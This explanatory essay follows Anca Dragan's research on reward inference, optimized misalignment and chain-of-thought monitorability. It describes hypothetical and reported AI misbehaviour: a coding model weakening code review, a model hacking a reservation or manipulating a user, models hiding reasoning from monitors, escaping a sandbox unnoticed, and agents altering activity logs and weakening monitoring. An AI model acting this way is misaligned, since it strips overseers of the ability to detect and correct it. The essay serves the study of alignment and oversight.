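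Brown writes that in the October 2023 lecture, Dragan mentioned a study of X, formerly Twitter, whose algorithm tended to suggest posts likely to provoke anger, especially about politics. She was explaining that people are not entirely rational. Someone may keep clicking on posts that enrage them without wanting more of them, but a system that assumes noisy rationality will count each click as a sign that they want more.

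Buteau also quotes a 2023 interview with Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, *Want to improve AI safety? Teach robots to ask humans what they want*, in which she said that "the bottleneck is more and more human understanding", where it used to be physical models and optimization methods. In his paraphrase, she again wanted systems to keep asking people what they want, and to defer to them. Asking would solve the lava problem, since the designer knows the answer as soon as someone mentions lava, but a robot can misread answers as well as actions.

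### When the model of the person is wrong

Dragan's short talk of December 9, 2023 was about such misreading, or human model misspecification. She said a lot of empirical evidence shows that a wrong human model leads to poor rewards. Some of it comes from *Human irrationality* (2021), in which Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various kinds of irrationality. They compared a robot that had the correct model of each person's irrationality with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself, which sometimes even helped the robot with the correct model.

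In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see a larger one at the top. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one.

No model of human behavior will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the reward inferred with it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error by its divergence from the person's real behavior, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which equals 0 when they match. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

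Their first theorem shows that for any human model and any set of observed choices from a continuous range, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as you like but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and her reward parameter determines which end she prefers. The robot assumes that she is noisily rational, which is true except that if she strongly prefers the 0 end, she also greatly overvalues a tiny region around 1. That region can be so small that the model is almost exactly right. But if the robot sees her pick 1, it will infer that she prefers that end, when she actually prefers 0.

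According to the theorem, the reward's squared error is more than half the largest possible value. That is slightly too strong, because an estimate of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can be off by at most 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. The proof supports a quarter, which is still a severe error.

The theorem depends on a person who behaves oddly at exactly the points the robot happens to observe. Those points are her most likely choices, but the region around them is so small that she would rarely land in it. Hong and colleagues considered this construction adversarial and unlikely in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible person, but it doesn't show that ordinary small errors are dangerous.

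The second theorem gives a guarantee under an extra assumption, strong log-concavity. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downward everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c, so it can't fall and then rise again. As an intuition, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. If both the person and the model meet this condition, then:

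average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between person and model

Suppose someone tends to put her cup down half a centimeter to the left of where she wants it, with a random spread of 1 centimeter, and a robot assumes she has no bias. The divergence is 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 and c is 1, so the bound on the squared error is 0.25. The robot's estimate of where she wants the cup will be half a centimeter off, which is exactly 0.25 when squared. If the robot's model accounts for half of her bias, its estimate will be a quarter of a centimeter off.

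Dragan said in the talk that log-concavity is "probably" not true of human behavior, "but almost". It can fail even for a sensible agent. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

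Dragan also described the result as a guarantee that the reward model gets better as the human model does, but the theorem guarantees only that the upper limit on the error falls. The error could still rise for a while below that limit, and if c is small, the limit may be too high to be useful. When c is 0.01, for example, the limit is 200 times the divergence.

The experiments were more reassuring than the theorems. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or who were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, the game from Reddy and colleagues' experiment, and trained a program to imitate them. The robot watched this program fly and had to infer where the landing pad was. It started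 with a model of a near-perfect player, and its guesses improved as the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into that model.

That mixture makes progress look easier than it is, because the researchers already knew the right answer and moved the model straight toward it. Someone studying real people may correct one bias and leave another in place. The program also imitated all ten players together, so the test didn't show how well a robot could learn what any one of them wanted.

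Dragan ended the talk by saying that she had been trying to model people for a long time and had made very little progress. She hoped that large AI models, which had learned a lot about human behavior, could help. But these models have the same problem. In the abstract of *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan writes that the reward models used to train them fail to capture what people value because developers misinterpret human feedback, and because the reward models pick up on other features that go along with good answers and are easier to learn.

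## From robots to Gemini: interviews and talks on AI safety, 2024 to 2026

Dragan was already responsible for the safety of Google's Gemini models when she talked to Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast in August 2024. According to summaries of the episode, she argued that safety should be part of an AI system's specification from the start, as it is for a bridge. The comparison is more useful for deciding when to do safety work than how to do it, because an engineer can specify the load a bridge must carry, but Dragan had argued since 2017 that nobody can write down everything an AI system should do.

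According to the same summaries, she wants developers to address present harms and catastrophic risks together. Google DeepMind advertised the episode with questions about both and recommended its Frontier Safety Framework as further reading. The framework, which the company published in May 2024, names capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous, such as skill at cyberattacks. The company has committed to testing for them early enough to add protections. These tests measure how much damage a model could do, not whether it has the right goal.

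Dragan and Fry also discussed how people's values differ. Another topic was scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work that is too hard for them to check unaided. For example, if a model writes a program too long for anyone to read, a second model might point out suspicious lines.

### Optimized misalignment

Two months later, Dragan gave a talk at FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop titled *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). The title suits her 2023 talk better, because this one was about optimized misalignment, or harm from an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. She explained this threat in detail, using the explanation that, in her experience, executives at Google and other companies found most convincing. She distinguished it from deliberate misuse, from systemic risks and from accidents, in which an AI with power over important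 decisions causes harm without aiming to. She did not claim that it was the most important of these threats.

Dragan thought that smart people were talking past each other about such risks. She cited Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, who called these worries science fiction. She also cited Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner in the audience, and summed up his view as "AI labs are playing dice with humanity's future". Her own view was closer to Bengio's, and the two had co-written a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. But she wanted to describe the technical path to harm clearly enough for skeptics to examine each step.

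The path begins when developers infer a goal from people's feedback and get it slightly wrong. They then deploy an agent that pursues this goal well, even in situations unlike its training, and the agent changes the world in ways people don't want. Dragan said this was already happening in 2024, but that the consequences were small because models could not yet do much and pursued goals poorly in new situations.

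Her main example, which she took from Rohin Shah, is a coding model whose developers give it good feedback whenever one of its changes is deployed. Some changes have subtle faults that reviewers miss, so the model learns to get changes deployed, which is not quite the same as writing changes people want. Dragan joked that some software engineers have this goal too, because deployed changes get them promoted.

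The difference hardly matters while people review every change. But suppose the developers come to trust the model, let it help with AI research and relax their review so that it can run experiments. The best way to get changes deployed may then be to weaken the review process. Anyone who wants to keep checking the code, or wants less of it, becomes an obstacle to the model. Dragan compared the resulting excess of code to the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

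The same goal can lead to opposite behavior, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model can expect to deploy 10 more changes if it behaves, 1,000 if it gets around the review, and none if someone catches it trying. If full review leaves it a 0.5% chance of success, trying is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 changes, so behaving is better. If relaxed review raises the chance to 5%, trying is worth 50 changes, so trying is better. A test under full review would have found nothing wrong.

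This calculation assumes that the model's goal extends to changes it might deploy much later. If its goal ends with the current task, it gains nothing by weakening future reviews. Dragan's argument allows for a longer-term goal, since she said a longer time horizon in deployment than in training could make new behavior optimal.

### How feedback teaches the wrong goal

Developers turned to RLHF because rewards are hard to write by hand, but Dragan said it had not solved the problem. She cited research from Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere on tasks where the researchers already knew the true reward. After RLHF, human evaluators rated the model higher even though its actual performance had worsened, because its answers had become harder to evaluate.

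People can only reward what they notice. In one of Dragan's examples, she asks a model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and puts her name on someone else's reservation. She sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs up, which she would not do if she knew about the hack. The model might also get a thumbs up by talking her into wanting to eat somewhere else without telling her the restaurant is full.

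Even people who see everything may reward the wrong answer. On a subject they don't know, they may prefer a convincing claim to a true one. Someone with an addiction may reward a model for encouraging it, even though she would like to quit. As Dragan put it, "our feedback sucks". She noted that these problems come before the harder ones, that people want different things and that AI may change what they want. She thought scalable oversight could help a great deal but doubted it would be perfect.

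Errors can also come from situations that never came up in training, like the lava in the inverse reward design experiments. Dragan's new example was a model that learns to make users experience happiness. Years later, new science makes it possible to give people a false impression that the world is wonderful. Nobody penalized that during training, because it wasn't possible then. She apologized that the example sounded a little like science fiction and asked the audience for a better one.

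Something can also be good in small amounts and bad in large ones. A tutor needs a little persuasion, but nobody wants a tutor that manipulates students. Suppose the true value of x units of persuasion is 2x − x², so half a unit is worth 0.75 and four units are worth −8. If raters only see half a unit, a reward model that assumes value rises in proportion to the amount will learn that persuasion is worth 1.5 points per unit. It will score four units at +6, and an agent will persuade more as it gets better at earning reward.

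Dragan's remedy, which she had brought from Berkeley, was to keep the system uncertain about the reward. Standard RLHF settles on a single best estimate, which doesn't reflect how little half a unit of persuasion reveals about four. But Dragan conceded that uncertainty doesn't help when people make the same mistake every time, such as approving of the hacked reservation.

Dragan lectured on the same subject at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. In the abstract, she writes that her experience with robots and cars was "coming in handy" for making Gemini useful and safe. A machine-written summary of the lecture lists the problems of biased feedback, gaps in what the feedback covers, and fragile AI judges, which are language models that score answers in place of people. These judges don't get tired or bored as human raters do, but if a judge's score depends on how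 an answer is worded, the model in training can learn to exploit the wording.

### The house of cards

Dragan said people usually raise two objections to the coding example. One is that it requires a model smart enough to scheme its way past reviewers but too dumb to know that nobody wants endless code.

She admitted that around 2015 she had worried about that kind of ignorance. She wondered how a robot told to clean up a room would know to leave a beautifully built house of cards alone. Shah tried to answer this with work, begun in her Berkeley lab, on inferring preferences from the state of a room. By 2024, Gemini could easily infer from a description of the scene that the person probably cares about the house of cards.

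Her worry had changed, because she now expected a capable model to know that people would disapprove. But "that's not the optimization target we give it", she said. Developers train the model to score well on a reward learned from flawed feedback, and they have no reliable way to build what the model knows about people into that reward.

An obvious response is to ask the model. Dragan called this promising but showed why it was not yet reliable. In her example, a model was asked whether it would be right to make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives were very costly. The model answered no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, because the happiness would be fake, but yes when asked for only a yes or no.

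One example can't show how common such reversals are, and the model may well have been able to give the better answer both times. But a developer training on its answers would still have to choose between them.

Dragan also admitted she had "no idea" what models know about human values. But her reply to the objection needs only the weaker claim that a model that can work out how to get past reviewers can also work out that they don't want endless code. That seems right for such a blatant case. It is less convincing for how much persuasion is too much, since people disagree about that.

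If Dragan is right, a model's knowledge of what people want can make a wrong goal more dangerous. A model that wrongly believes people want endless code has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people will have many chances to correct it. But if the model knows they don't want the code, it can succeed on a large scale only by hiding its actions or preventing people from stopping it. Dragan's point about the mistaken model depends on developers training models to ask for oversight before consequential decisions, which she thought they must do anyway.

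### Planning inside the network

The other objection is that a model won't pursue its goal coherently in a situation it didn't encounter in training. It might learn to get code deployed but not work out that weakening the review is now the best way to do so. Dragan called this a crux. If models can't pursue goals coherently in new situations, she said, "I think we're okay".

She then described how they might learn to. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. People plan, so a model that predicts them well may come to represent how the world works, guess what someone is trying to achieve and work out what that person will do next. Later training might then attach this planning ability to a goal of the model's own. Dragan had once been reassured that reinforcement learning seemed too weak to discover clever schemes. In this scenario it doesn't need to,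 because the model can already plan and training only has to find, by chance, a goal that produces behavior that looks good.

The model might learn goals along with the planning. Since people often seek power, a model that learns to explain their behavior could end up seeking it too.

Dragan's other route is based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and trains its neural network to choose good ones. Developers could do something similar with a language model. The model would predict the results of possible actions, and a search procedure would look for ways to reach many different goals. Training one network to match the search results for all those goals might teach it to plan for a new goal without the search.

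Dragan said her list was not complete. A model might infer its goal from its instructions, or use rules of thumb that work well enough in new situations without any general planner. She mentioned early research that had found signs of temporal difference learning inside language models, in which a system improves its estimate of how good a situation is by comparing it with its estimate for the next one. This is still some way short of making long-term plans.

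She claimed that it is very hard to prove that none of these things will happen. This is a good reason to prepare for them, but it doesn't show that they are likely, and Ng could accept her claim without giving up his view.

Dragan was fairly comfortable with models that plan in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering or acting, because people can read it. She worried more about planning that happens entirely inside the network.

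### How long the reasoning will stay readable

In July 2025 Dragan and Bengio were among about 40 researchers who signed the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that monitors can look for signs of intended misbehavior in a model's written reasoning. It calls the method imperfect, because some misbehavior will get past it, and fragile, because changes in how developers build models could make the reasoning less informative. It asks developers to take this into account.

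The evidence that followed supported the method at first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehavior than watching only its actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggested they would struggle to hide anything there.

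Monitorability fell in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Researchers who had co-signed the 2025 paper were arguing in public, according to TNW (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

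Shah and Dragan's essay, *The case for reasoning transparency*, appeared that month among the first publications of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for ideas about artificial general intelligence. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute launched on September 16. Its website includes a disclaimer that its essays are not Google's official view.

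Shah and Dragan argue that the loss of readable reasoning is not inevitable. Сизов (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* that they suggest two possible rules. One would limit a model's "opaque serial depth", the number of steps it can compute one after another without writing anything readable. The other would require developers to show that a less transparent system is still as easy to monitor.

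Suppose a network has 100 layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. It can do about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something down and continue from there. If its designers run the same layers ten times, it can do about 1,000. The model then needs to write out less of its reasoning, even if nobody intended to hide it.

Two months later, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki, Jeffrey Wang and 13 other colleagues (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, as the essay's concern with depth would suggest, but so did lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about text. At a perplexity of 4, a model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.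 Developers try to lower perplexity when they train a language model, so making the model better may also make its reasoning harder to monitor.

This is a problem for the essay's first proposal. A limit on depth would rule out some designs, but a model could still get better at using the depth it has. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong user draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with more unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

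Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over their written reasoning. In March, OpenAI had found that this control fell with more training after the initial stage, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will be harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

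The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December from its own tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

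The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) includes AISI's figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model that can do this may be able to plan other things without writing them down, although the math results don't show that it does.

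AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI explicitly asked for the omission, the test doesn't show how often models hide things in normal use.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor could not read the model's reasoning, so if anything, the result supports Dragan and Shah's case for keeping that option.

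Google's Gemini 4 Argon also noted in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was present. Both findings make a chain of thought less reassuring when it shows no sign of a problem.

According to the same news report, OpenAI said its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of its internal work, which resembles Dragan's coding example. This makes her scenario harder to dismiss as science fiction, although an agent without any long-term goal might do the same to remove an obstacle to its current task. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the outside evaluation group METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

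AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety Dragan described in an official post in October, is less monitorable than earlier versions. Argon would have failed Shah and Dragan's second rule if the rule had applied to it, with earlier Gemini models as the standard.
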